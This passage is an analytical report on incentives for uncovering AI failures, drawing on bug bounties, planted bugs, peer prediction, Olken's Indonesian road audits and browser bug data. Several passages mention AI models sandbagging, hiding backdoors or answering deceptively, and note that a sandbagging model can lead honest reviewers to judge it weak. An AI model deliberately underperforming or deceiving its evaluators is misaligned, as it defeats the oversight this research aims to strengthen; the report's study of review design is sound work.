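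The model also assumes that searchers care only about average earnings. With a $100,000 prize and 159 searchers, each has about a 1 in 200 chance of collecting it. Anyone who dislikes that gamble will want a larger prize or won't enter. Some of the hunters interviewed had already dismissed critical bugs as too unlikely to find. Google's large increase in rewards gives some evidence of how hunters respond in practice.

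A larger prize also makes false reports more tempting. If a made-up report costs $1 to generate and the prize is $10,000, the report is worth sending when the chance that a judge wrongly accepts it is above 1 in 10,000. With a $100,000 prize, that threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. The maintainers of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, ended their rewards "to remove the incentives for submitting made up lies", according to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that curl had received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024, and that each one took longer to check. Ending rewards may also discourage honest hunters. A developer that expects many false reports might do better to require stronger proof, though hunters would then have even less reason to look for failures that are hard to prove.

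A reviewer paid for her time doesn't have to convince a judge to get paid, so she can work on failures that would never earn a bounty. The developer can also tell her where to look, but it is hard to know how thoroughly she searched. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker on a fixed wage puts in only as much effort as she is willing to give without a bonus. A reviewer who finds no hidden tendencies after a month may have searched thoroughly or may have run only a few standard tests. The developer could check by planting failures and seeing whether she finds them.

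Hired reviewers can also displace unpaid ones. If five hired reviewers look for the easy failure alongside the public, and a failure they find earns no bounty, five outsiders drop out, so the total stays at 16 reviewers and coverage at 81%. If they look for the hard failure while the prize is $10,000, they displace nobody, because nobody else was looking for it. In the *Crowdsearch* model, people who search regardless of the reward always reduce entry by others, and they can raise or lower the chance of success.

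Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. For AI review, this suggests bounties for attacks that a judge can rerun and salaries for work on failures that are harder to measure, such as sandbagging. McDonald's and Burger King had a similar division. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives on sales or profit, whereas franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to ownership, because a franchisee looks after the restaurant's long-term value in any case, but a manager with a strong sales bonus might neglect it.

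When pay doesn't depend on results, instructions have more influence on what people search for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and had an AI attacker follow 45 sets of instructions in 22,500 attacks. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between, while explicit definitions of harm produced fewer. Incentives in the exercises they reviewed ranged from fixed payments and prizes to appeals to help with AI safety. The experiment did not vary these incentives, so it can't show whether people would look for different failures under different pay.

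A developer can offer a **partial award** for an incomplete result, such as a technique that gets past some of a model's safeguards but not all. In the table, a $6,000 award for a halfway result attracts nine people, while a single $16,000 prize for the complete result attracts nobody. But someone who has collected the $6,000 may stop there. If getting from halfway to the full result takes another week, all nine people may search only for halfway results and never look for the failure the developer wanted to find.

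Splitting the prize among several finders of the same failure is another kind of partial award, and it works less well. Suppose the developer splits the $10,000 prize for the easy failure into $6,000 for one finder and $4,000 for a second. The second payment goes unclaimed when only one person succeeds, so searching pays less. Entry falls from 16 people to 9, and coverage falls from 81% to 61%. A single prize also gives the highest chance of a find in the *Crowdsearch* model, although a developer that takes its payouts into account may prefer another arrangement. Paying second finders is still useful when judging is difficult, because two independent reports are better evidence than one.

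### Planting a failure to attract searchers

Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, suggest that developers put an artificial bug into a system and pay for finding it, to attract people who may also find real bugs. Their model has any number of possible real bugs, each with its own probability of existing, value to the developer and difficulty. People decide once whether to search, and anyone who does has a chance of finding each bug in the system. The developer can promise only a limited total in prizes, which it divides among real and planted bugs, and it decides how hard the planted ones will be to find.

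A prize attracts people only to the extent that they expect to win it. A prize for a bug that may not exist, and that few would find if it did, therefore attracts few people. The same prize attracts the most people when the developer has planted the bug and every searcher is certain to find it.

One planted bug is enough because planted bugs serve only to attract searchers. Suppose a developer has planted two, one easier to find than the other. The developer can drop the harder one and raise the prize for the easier one until searching is as attractive as before. The same people then search and find the same real bugs, and the average payout is unchanged. The developer promises no more prize money in total, and usually less, because each dollar offered for an easier bug attracts more people.

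Planting a bug helps exactly when the developer wants more people to search than it could attract by spending its whole budget on prizes for real bugs. This is more likely when real bugs are valuable to find, when they probably exist, or when the budget is small. One worked example has two potential searchers, whose search costs lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A real bug exists with probability ½, each searcher would find it with probability ½, and the developer values it at 2 but can promise only ½ in prizes. Planting a bug raises the developer's expected gain after prizes from 0.088 to 0.111, and raises the chance of finding the real bug, if it exists, from about 12% to 21%. A planted bug would add nothing if the budget were 16/17 or more.

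The model assumes that searchers are indifferent to risk and find each bug independently. Its most doubtful assumption for AI systems is that anyone who decides to search will look for every kind of failure. A searcher who comes for an easy planted jailbreak can collect the prize and leave without testing for bias. The developer could place the planted failure where people would find it only by doing work that might also expose real ones, such as a long task for an AI agent. But that would make the planted failure harder to find and so less attractive to searchers. The advice to make it as easy as possible to find holds only if people keep searching after they find it.

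Searchers also need to trust the offer. A developer could claim that a real bug was the planted one and pay the lower prize, or it could advertise a planted bug that doesn't exist. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske suggest that the developer publish a cryptographic commitment before the search begins. This is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the planted bug but lets everyone check afterwards that the developer didn't change the bug's description. A notary could serve the same purpose.

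Planted bugs can also make triage easier. On the major bounty platforms, fewer than a quarter of submissions are valid. A developer could first read the reports of people who also found the planted bug, since they have at least examined the system. Counting those people would also let the developer estimate how many are searching, which it couldn't do from ordinary reports alone.

### Paying for agreement when nobody can judge

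All these remedies except paying reviewers for their time require somebody to confirm the failure. Peer prediction is a way to pay for honest reports when nobody can confirm them. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced a method in which each reviewer's pay depends on how well her report predicts another reviewer's report on the same thing.

Suppose that reviewers read a chatbot's medical answers and call each one dangerous or safe. An average reviewer considers 20% of answers dangerous. When one reviewer considers an answer dangerous, there is a 60% chance that a second one will agree. When the first considers it safe, there is a 10% chance that the second will see a danger. The developer turns a report of "dangerous" into a forecast of 0.6 and a report of "safe" into a forecast of 0.1. It then pays

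$100 × (1 − (forecast − *y*)²),

where *y* is 1 if the second reviewer says "dangerous" and 0 otherwise. If the second reviewer is honest, somebody who sees a danger expects $76 for reporting it and $51 for hiding it. Somebody who sees none expects $91 for saying so and $66 for inventing one. Honesty pays either way.

But if everyone says "safe" without reading the answers, each reviewer earns $99 every time, compared with an average of $88 for honest work. Once the others do this, nobody gains by reporting a danger. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that a simpler method works better if trusted experts can check a few cases. The developer pays for some randomly chosen reports only if they agree with an expert's view, and pays for the rest unconditionally. Gao and colleagues show that this gives stronger incentives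 than a large set of peer-prediction methods while needing less of the experts' time. Random checks look like the better choice for AI failures that are expensive but possible to confirm.

In the first laboratory test of peer prediction, online workers reported a simple signal less truthfully under the mechanism than when they had no incentive to be truthful (*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, 2024). *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that reporting the signal took almost no effort, and that nobody had told the workers that honesty could be an equilibrium. A fixed payment might do worse if reviewers had to spend hours on each report.

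Later methods address some of these weaknesses. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models. They scored each model's answer by how much it improved a separate model's predictions of the other models' answers. If everyone gives the same empty answer, it earns nothing because it doesn't improve those predictions. When reviewers share the same prior beliefs, everyone's expected payoff is highest in the equilibrium where all of them report honestly. If their beliefs differ, a large and diverse group can approximately compensate. The method distinguished honest from deceptive models even when the model making the predictions was more than 100 times smaller than they were. A model acting as an ordinary judge did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. These experiments rewarded AI models for truthful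 answers and did not test rewarding people for finding failures.

Guarantees that honest reporting is the best strategy usually concern average pay, so they may not hold for people who dislike risk. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, designed a method for yes-or-no reports under which honesty is best for anyone who prefers more money to less. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, proved a similar result for rankings. Reviewers could, for example, rank answers from most to least harmful.

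Failures that few people notice are harder to reward, because a reviewer who sees one will expect others to disagree. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) addresses this by having people give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. The scoring favours answers that turn out more common than people predicted. If reviewers expect 1% to report a subtle bias and 5% do, those 5% score well.

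These methods work only if what one reviewer sees is related to what others see. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a failed attempt to elicit honest grades. The score was independent of what the grader had observed, so giving the same grade every time scored at least as well as grading honestly. The same problem arises when only one reviewer has the access needed to see a backdoor, because the other reports contain no trace of it. If a model is sandbagging and all the reviewers see only its poor scores, they will honestly agree that it is weak, and peer prediction will reward them for saying so.

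## Field experiments on community monitoring and audits

The economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment that comes close to the missing comparison between a crowd and a paid team. He randomly assigned community monitoring, government audits, both or neither to more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road, and engineers then measured how much of the money had gone missing. The villagers, who were volunteers and would have to live with the road, resembled outsiders in open review, while the auditors, who drew a salary and could inspect the accounts, resembled reviewers in paid central review.

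### The experiment

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 villages in East and Central Java. Each had won a grant to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The grant was typically about $8,800, more than a village government usually spent in a year. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers, and it had to account for the money at three public meetings. Only 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults usually attended, and most of them belonged to the local elite.

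Officials could steal by overstating how much material suppliers had delivered or how much it had cost. Javanese villagers often work on public projects for free, so officials could also bill the project for wages and keep the money.

After the villages had fixed their budgets but before construction began, Olken introduced three treatments:

- In 283 villages, officials learned that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect their accounts and their road. Elsewhere the chance was about 4%. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly risked public shame and losing the next election.
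- In 199 villages, Olken's team sent out 300 or 500 invitations before each accountability meeting, enough for about half of all households. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend a meeting uninvited, and the village head normally decides whom to invite.
- In another 202 villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Villagers returned it to a sealed box, and a researcher read a summary aloud at the meeting.

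Olken assigned the audits separately from the other two treatments, so some villages received both an audit and invitations.

To measure theft, engineers visited each village unannounced, dug ten holes in its road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel the road contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears during construction. The gap between what a village reported spending and what its road should have cost averaged 24%. That figure depends on the results from the test roads, but those results have little effect on comparisons between villages.

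The engineers' estimate gave Olken an independent measure of how much spending was missing. Reviewers of AI systems almost never have such a measure of the failures there are to find. The table shows how each treatment changed missing spending, in percentage points. The ranges cover three versions of the analysis, which adjust differently for location and engineering team.

| Treatment | Main road items together | Unskilled labour | Materials |
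|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −4.8 to −8.5 | −4.1 to −9.0 | −3.4 to −7.8 |
| Invitations | −2.1 to −3.0 | −14.3 to −21.5 | +0.5 to +1.4 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −1.5 to −2.4 | −9.0 to −13.2 | −1.0 to −2.8 |

Audits cut missing spending on roads from 27.7% to 19.2%, a fall of nearly a third. The lowest of Olken's three estimates, 4.8 percentage points, could be due to chance, but that analysis in effect leaves out 13 of the 50 groups of villages within which he randomised. When he included culverts, retaining walls and other side works, all three estimates were close to 9 points. His overall figure of about 8 points looks reasonable.

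The threat of an audit seems to have reduced theft by officials more than the audit itself did. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages they visited only afterwards.

The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people and increased the number of villagers from outside the elite from 16 to 29. Where there were comment forms, villagers filled in about 140 of them per meeting. But possible corruption came up at only about 7% of meetings, and only 3% of meetings ended in serious action, such as replacing a supplier or agreeing that somebody should return money. Invitations, with or without forms, made a discussion of corruption nearly 3 percentage points more likely. Only invitations with forms made serious action more likely, by 1.5 percentage points.

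Adding forms to the invitations did not lead more meetings to discuss corruption, so the forms probably revealed few hidden problems. Olken suggests that the forms showed villagers how many others were unhappy, which made it safer to side with anyone who challenged the officials. A public list of complaints about an AI product might similarly show users that others were unhappy too, even if the developer already knew about every problem on it.

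### Private stake or visibility

Invitations alone roughly halved missing wages, from 36.9% to 18.0%, but had no measurable effect on missing materials. Materials accounted for 68% of road spending and unskilled labour for 20%, so total missing spending hardly changed.

The result for wages is less certain than its size suggests. Only one of the three estimates is significant at the 5% level, and a method that gives less weight to extreme villages produces a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The data also cannot rule out some effect on materials, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 9.

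The contrast between wages and materials may have arisen because villagers could see wage theft more easily, or because workers had a private stake in stopping it. If officials had billed the project for a man's unpaid work, he could demand the wages for himself, whereas everybody would share the benefit of a thicker layer of rock. The volunteer's dilemma predicts that people will act more readily for a private benefit than for a shared one.

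Olken tried to distinguish between these explanations in two ways. He first used a survey that asked villagers how likely corruption was in the road project. Their suspicions rose with inflated prices for materials but were almost unrelated to missing wages or missing quantities of material. If anything, villagers knew more about theft from the materials budget than about stolen wages, so better information doesn't seem to explain why invitations reduced only wage theft. He then compared villages by where their workers lived. Invitations reduced missing wages less when more workers came from other villages and so could not attend the meetings. Olken prefers the private-stake explanation, but he calls the second result speculative because the share of outside workers was not randomly assigned.

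His inference is plausible but not strong. The survey sampled villagers in general and asked about corruption in the project as a whole. A worker who had volunteered his labour would have had no reason to suspect anything until he heard at the meeting that the accounts listed him as paid. He could then prove the theft, which nobody could do for a missing truckload of rock. A worker from another village missed the chance to find out and to complain. The invitations therefore gave local workers both evidence and a place to complain, and neither test can separate the effects of the two.

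A cleaner test would need theft that villagers could easily see but that hurt them all equally. Inflated prices come closest, because villagers know what sand and rock cost and overpaying wastes money meant for everybody's road. But prices were hardly inflated on average, so there was little for the invitations to reduce. The experiment shows that people may act when they have both a private stake and a way to check, but not whether either would be enough alone.

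### Theft that villagers could not detect

Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, examined the villagers' suspicions more closely, using 3,691 survey responses from 477 of the villages. Villagers could distinguish between theft from the road and general corruption in the village, but they knew little about the theft. When missing spending was 10% higher than average, a villager was only 0.8% more likely to report any corruption in the project.

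Villagers could spot inflated prices but not inflated quantities, which even trained engineers find hard to judge without careful measurement. Officials stole almost entirely by inflating quantities, which they overstated by about 24% on average, while the prices they reported were about 1% below the market prices that surveyors found. Olken concludes that officials may have chosen the method that villagers were least able to detect.

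The figures support this, with two reservations. Villages may have received bulk discounts that the surveyors could not get, in which case the comparison missed some price inflation by officials. Officials may also have been trying to avoid detection by the auditors, who can check a price more easily than the amount of rock under a road.

In 2007 Olken stressed that villagers had little incentive to monitor materials, and in 2009 that they could not monitor them well without outside help. Both can be true. Telling villagers how much rock was missing might have changed little if each had waited for somebody else to complain. Paying them to attend meetings would not have helped them see what was under the gravel.

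Suspicion also depended on who was asked. A villager with 10% more schooling was about 2% more likely to report corruption in the same road. A 10% rise in missing spending made a smaller difference. People in ethnically mixed villages reported more corruption, but less money was missing there. This may be because people who distrust their neighbours watch them more closely. Attendance at accountability meetings was 22% higher in these villages, which fits that explanation but is only a correlation.

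If Olken had measured corruption by suspicion, he would have reached nearly the opposite conclusions. Audits would have seemed to do little and invitations to make corruption worse, perhaps because the invitations drew attention to it. Developers who count user complaints have the same problem, since a new reporting button can double complaints even if the system hasn't changed.

### What the audits left behind

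Even when an audit was certain, about 19% of road spending was missing. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most were breaches of procedure. In half of the villages, the daily expenditure ledger did not follow the rules. In 38%, officials had not bought materials through the proper process, and in 17% they lacked receipts. In one case, auditors could find no receipt for 300 sacks of cement, which looks suspicious but doesn't prove theft. The auditors had enough evidence to prosecute in few cases, if any.

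When auditors scored a village's administration one standard deviation better, its missing spending was about 5.5 points lower. Their scores for the road itself had no clear relationship with missing spending. The auditors inspected the construction, but only core samples showed how much material was missing. Inside access to the records gave the auditors a good idea of where money had gone missing, but not the kind of proof that would have led to punishment.

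Audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so risked punishment by voters. Olken estimates that they cut missing spending to about 6% in those villages. An audit of an AI company may likewise achieve little if nobody with power over the company acts on the findings.

Some of the corruption may also have moved elsewhere. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely, when only 30% of households overall had such work. The auditors did not check who got the jobs, so officials may have turned to favouring relatives when stealing money became riskier. Officials who expected an audit may instead have wanted workers they could trust, but then they should also have hired more people with wide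 social connections, and they did not. Relatives of officials were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken treats all this as suggestive. It fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that measuring only some activities changes how people divide their effort among them, except that here the activities are forms of corruption.

The audits probably saved more than they cost. Each one cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. After allowing for villagers' time, the cost of raising taxes and the longer life of a better-built road, Olken estimates a net gain of about $245 per village. A 50% chance of an audit might have been better value, since it would cost half as much and might deter nearly as many officials.

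### Elite capture

Community monitoring can fail when the people under scrutiny influence who does the monitoring, a problem economists call elite capture. Olken tested for it by varying who handed out the invitations and comment forms. Schoolchildren took them home in some villages, and neighbourhood heads, who had ties to the village government, distributed them in others.

Comment forms cut missing spending on roads by 5 to 9 percentage points when children delivered them. When neighbourhood heads delivered them, missing spending was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than in villages with no forms or invitations, though this difference could be due to chance. The completed forms that the heads had delivered were also about 10% more favourable to the project, even though more money was missing in those villages. The heads had apparently given the forms to people who were likely to approve.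 For invitations sent without forms, it made no clear difference who delivered them.

The AI counterpart is a developer that decides which outsiders can examine its system. Even if it doesn't bribe or silence anyone, inviting researchers who have been friendly in the past, or who study problems it already knows how to fix, will produce more favorable reports than a random sample would. A developer could reduce this risk by choosing some reviewers at random from everyone who qualifies, or by letting an independent body choose them. Public bounties are less exposed to this risk because anyone may enter, though the developer still sets the scope and judges the reports.

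### Whether audits discourage volunteers

An audit might weaken community monitoring by making volunteers feel unnecessary. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data under the same main title and compared the effect of participation with and without a certain audit. They combined the villages that received only invitations with those that also received comment forms. Average missing spending on roads was as follows:

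| | No invitations | Invitations through schools | Invitations through neighbourhood heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% chance of an audit | 30.3% | 21.2% | 30.5% |
| Certain audit | 19.2% | 20.1% | 18.2% |

Where no audit was due, invitations through schools cut missing spending by 8 to 10 points, about as much as an audit did by itself. Where an audit was certain, they achieved almost nothing. Gonzalez and colleagues call this crowding out and explain it with a simple model. A villager takes part if

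λ + Δφ × ξ ≥ *c*,

where λ is the satisfaction she gets from taking part, Δφ is how much she raises the chance of stopping theft, ξ is what an honestly built road is worth to her, and *c* is her cost of taking part. Suppose the road is worth $20 to her, a meeting costs her $2 in time, and she gets no satisfaction from going. If her presence raises the chance of stopping theft from 20% to 35%, she gains $3 on average, so she goes. If an audit has already raised that chance to 80% and she can only bring it to 85%, she gains $1 and stays at home.

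Olken concluded that grassroots monitoring had little effect on average. The reanalysis suggests that he got this result partly because nearly half of the villages expected an audit. This would be an important correction, but the evidence for it is weak. The effect of 8 to 10 points applies only to invitations sent through schools. When both ways of sending invitations are combined, participation cut missing spending by about 4 points in villages that were not certain to be audited, and this difference could be due to chance.

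The case for crowding out also depends on the difference between two effects, which is harder to measure than either effect alone. The main estimate is 10.7 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. That probability rises to 24% if the analysis adjusts for the engineering teams instead of the location. If the analysis includes the side works, the probability is about 50%, and participation seems to have cut missing spending by roughly 4 points even in audited villages. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2025, *Economic Development and Cultural Change*) state in their abstract that the effect of participation drops by more than 90% in audited villages, which is more exact than these data can support.

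Records of the meetings partly support the theory. Invitations brought 10.5 more ordinary villagers to each meeting in villages where an audit was certain and 13 more in the other villages, a difference that could be due to chance. They made discussion of corruption more likely by the same amount in both groups. But they made serious action more likely only where an audit was not certain, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. About 24 ordinary villagers attended the average meeting in both groups, so audits did not keep people away, but they may have made those who came less inclined to act.

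The pattern in missing spending could also have arisen without crowding out. Officials may give up some theft under any serious threat but continue the theft they consider safe. If either an audit or a well-attended meeting is enough of a threat, adding the other achieves nothing, even when villagers are as vigilant as before. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that only a change in the effect of participation can explain the results, because the audits were the same everywhere. But that effect could have changed because officials behaved differently, even if villagers did not.

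They also estimate that invitations through schools are nearly three times as cost-effective as audits, with a net benefit of $714 per village. This figure subtracts $31 for villagers' time but not the cost of printing the invitations, delivering them or running the program.

Audits and volunteers may work better together if volunteers' reports direct the auditors. In *Combining Top-down and Bottom-up Accountability*, Serra ran a laboratory game in which players acting as officials could demand bribes. Audits alone did little, but officials demanded fewer bribes when citizens could report them and a report could lead to punishment. Citizens in this game have more reason to take part because their reports can trigger the penalty. Dunn Smith, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes a study of infrastructure in Peru where corruption fell sharply when civil society groups and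 government agencies worked together. For an AI developer, this suggests telling users that their reports will be investigated by paid reviewers, not just that experts have tested the system.

### Later trials of community monitoring

The most encouraging result for community monitoring came from an experiment with 50 rural health facilities in Uganda, which Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson reported in *Power to the People* (2009). Local organisations gave villagers information about their facility's performance, then helped them and the staff agree on improvements that the villagers could monitor. A year later, more people were using the facilities and deaths among children under five had fallen by about a third. Patients and parents had a direct interest in better care and could see whether a nurse turned up.

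Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson tested a very similar program in 376 Ugandan health centres and reported the results in *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019). The quality of treatment and patients' satisfaction improved slightly, but use of the centres and child mortality did not change. The researchers found no evidence that citizen monitoring had caused even the small improvements. Because this trial was more than seven times as large, it is the better guide to what such a program would do elsewhere. It also counts against a simple version of the private-stake theory, since few people have a stronger stake in a service than the parents of a sick child.

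A private stake may not help if complaints go to someone who cannot act on them. *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability* (2020), about another field experiment in Uganda, suggests that citizen monitoring often fails because the information never reaches officials with the authority to punish mismanagement. A user who tells a customer service agent about an AI system's dangerous answer may have the same problem.

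Monitoring did somewhat better in the coordinated Metaketa III trials, published by Tara Slough and her co-authors in 2021. The trials introduced community monitoring of shared resources, such as forests and water, to 400 communities in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, and compared them with 347 others. On average, people used slightly less of the resource, and they were somewhat more satisfied and better informed. Communities chose particular people as monitors, and the organisers trained them and gave them incentives. The programs therefore did not depend on people volunteering to monitor a shared resource, where free-riding is a serious risk. This makes the trials better evidence for local reviewers with an assigned task than for an open call to the public.

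### Who pays the auditor

Olken's auditors worked for the government, but private auditors often depend on the companies they examine. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), describes a two-year experiment that tested different rules with 473 plants.

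In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors working under the old rules had routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

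The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Random assignment may have mattered just as much, because an auditor who gave a bad report no longer risked losing the client. The repeat measurements would also have discouraged lying, no matter how the auditors were paid.

The random assignment of auditors is at least as useful a lesson for AI as the fee. A central fund would not remove the pressure on evaluators such as METR, which charge no fees but still need developers' goodwill for access. Requiring developers to accept whichever qualified auditor a third party assigned would be closer to the Gujarat design. Second auditors could also repeat a sample of the first auditor's tests, which is easiest for failures that another team can reproduce with the same access.

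The Gujarat auditors had a well-defined quantity to measure, and they mostly needed a reason to report it honestly. Independence makes an auditor more likely to report what she finds, but it doesn't improve her ability to find it, so someone looking for hidden tendencies in an AI model may be completely honest and still find nothing.

### Known officials and unknown flaws

The same limit applies to the experiments on deterrence. In Java, villagers and auditors knew who controlled the money and roughly what a road should contain, and the officials could decide to steal less. A developer who expects an inspection can't remove a jailbreak until somebody finds it, often without knowing what kind of flaw to look for. We therefore can't use the 8-point fall in missing spending to estimate the share of jailbreaks that auditors would find.

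The evidence does apply to developers' own conduct. A company can skip a safety test, overstate a result or ignore a report, and it may be less likely to do so if it knows that auditors will check. The analogy is closest when the company has made a specific promise, such as testing every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. An auditor can then compare the promise with the company's records, much as Olken compared reported spending with the road. Ordinary users would not see such a breach, just as the villagers did not see that rock was missing.

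Failures can accumulate where reviewers cannot see them, even when nobody is hiding them. Suppose a system has 100 failures that outsiders can see and 100 that they cannot, and outsiders find 80 of the visible ones. Once the developer fixes those, 100 of the remaining 120 failures (83%) are invisible to outsiders. The next round of open review will find fewer problems, which could make the system look safer than it is. In Java, engineers corrected that kind of mistake by taking core samples. To do the same, an AI developer would need planted failures or reviewers with deeper access.

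Crowding out may or may not carry over to AI systems, but testing it would be fairly easy. A developer could tell a random half of its users that a paid team is reviewing the system, tell the others nothing, and compare what the two groups report. If Gonzalez and colleagues are right, the users who know about the team should send fewer reports about problems that affect everyone, such as biased or misleading answers. Their refund requests should fall less, because a review of the system doesn't get them a refund.

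## What the records of software bug bounties show

Netscape offered an early bug bounty in 1995, and software companies now have much longer records of paying outsiders to find bugs than AI developers do. Some software companies also log the bugs their own staff find, so researchers can compare a crowd with a paid team working on the same product. The logs don't include the cost of either side's search, so they can't show which finds more bugs for the same money.

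### Hunters, staff and attackers

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compares security reports from inside and outside the companies behind two web browsers. It covers 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Internal reports made up 52% of the Chromium total and 70% of the Firefox total. The Chromium figure includes reports from ClusterFuzz, a Google tool that feeds the browser huge numbers of malformed inputs and records the crashes.

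A bug report is worth most when an attacker would soon have found the same bug. If nobody else would ever have found it, the fix protects no one, and publishing it may alert attackers to a bug that some users haven't patched yet. Researchers can't directly observe how likely an attacker is to find a given bug, so Atefi and colleagues instead used the probability of rediscovery, which is the share of bugs that a second hunter reported independently of the first. They identified rediscoveries from reports that developers had marked as duplicates, and ignored repeat reports by the same person.

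They compared stable releases, which the public uses, with development releases, which mostly testers and bug hunters use:

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hunters who reported bugs | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Bugs that somebody rediscovered | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Average days until a patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

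In Chromium, bugs in stable releases attracted 6.5 times as many hunters and stayed open 6.5 times as long, but hunters rediscovered them only twice as often. Atefi and colleagues conclude that these bugs are harder to find, because people catch many of the easy ones during development. The evidence from Firefox is less clear, since hunters had less time to rediscover bugs in its stable releases.

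Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after a report and then declined slowly. This suggests that a limited number of bugs are easy to find and that the rest can stay hidden for a long time. More than 90% of the reported bugs in stable releases had only one finder, although patches often removed bugs before a second person could find them. Patches also reduce the overlap between two lists of finds, so comparing the lists to estimate how many bugs remain gives too high a number.

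Reports from company staff and from outsiders differed in every respect Atefi and colleagues tested: release stage, severity, type of weakness, component and programming language. In Chromium, 79% of outside reports concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of internal ones. Staff there most often found memory buffer errors (32.5%), where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Outsiders most often found cases where the program used memory it had already released. In Firefox, buffer errors were the most common type for both groups, but staff found the most bugs in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, while outsiders found the most in the code that handles the structure of web pages.

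ClusterFuzz may explain part of the difference in Chromium, since automated testing is good at finding errors that crash a program. Outsiders may also prefer to search the version they use. Atefi and colleagues see the differences as evidence that hunters complement staff. That is probably right, but staff might have found many of the hunters' bugs later without them.

They also state that outside reports are more common than internal ones among critical bugs, but their totals for Firefox don't support this. About 26% of the 1,837 outside reports on Firefox were critical, so outside reports made up fewer than 500 of the 1,420 critical reports in the data.

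The comparison with attackers rests on only 37 Chromium bugs and 18 Firefox bugs known to have been exploited. All the exploited Chromium bugs affected stable releases, and 71% were high severity, compared with 45% of outside reports. In Firefox, 89% of exploited bugs affected stable releases and 63% were critical. Exploited Firefox bugs were most often in XPConnect, which links JavaScript to the browser's internal components, but outsiders rarely reported bugs there.

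These figures may reflect what attackers choose to use more than what they can find. An attacker has little reason to exploit a minor bug or a version that few people run. The XPConnect result is more worrying because hunters may have neglected that part of the browser, though with 18 cases the result could easily be chance.

Atefi and colleagues suggest basing hunters' rewards on more than severity. Critical bugs already get plenty of attention. In both browsers, hunters rediscovered them more often than most other bugs, even though developers patched them fastest. In Chromium, hunters also rediscovered low-severity bugs more often than moderate or high-severity ones. Low-severity bugs may be easier to find, but hunters also had more time to find them again, because these bugs stayed open for an average of 114 days, three times as long as high-severity bugs.

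### Why hunters move on

Most bounties get many of their finds soon after launch. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Thomas Maillart and his co-authors studied the payment records of 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for other organisations, from the end of 2013 to early 2016. The weekly number of finds fell roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the number of weeks since launch. A program with 100 finds in its first week would have about 40 in its tenth and 16 in its hundredth. At that rate, running a bounty for twice as long brings in only about 50% more finds. Twitter's weekly finds, however, stayed almost constant, and those of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

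Programs with more hunters had slightly more finds per hunter. Total finds scaled as *h*^1.10, where *h* is the number of hunters, so a program with twice as many hunters had 2.14 times as many finds. This seems to be only limited support for the idea that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow, because it compares different programs. A popular company with a large product probably attracts more hunters and also has more bugs. The payment records also appear to leave out hunters who found nothing. If so, every hunter counted has at least one find, so the number of finds can't be lower than the number of hunters.

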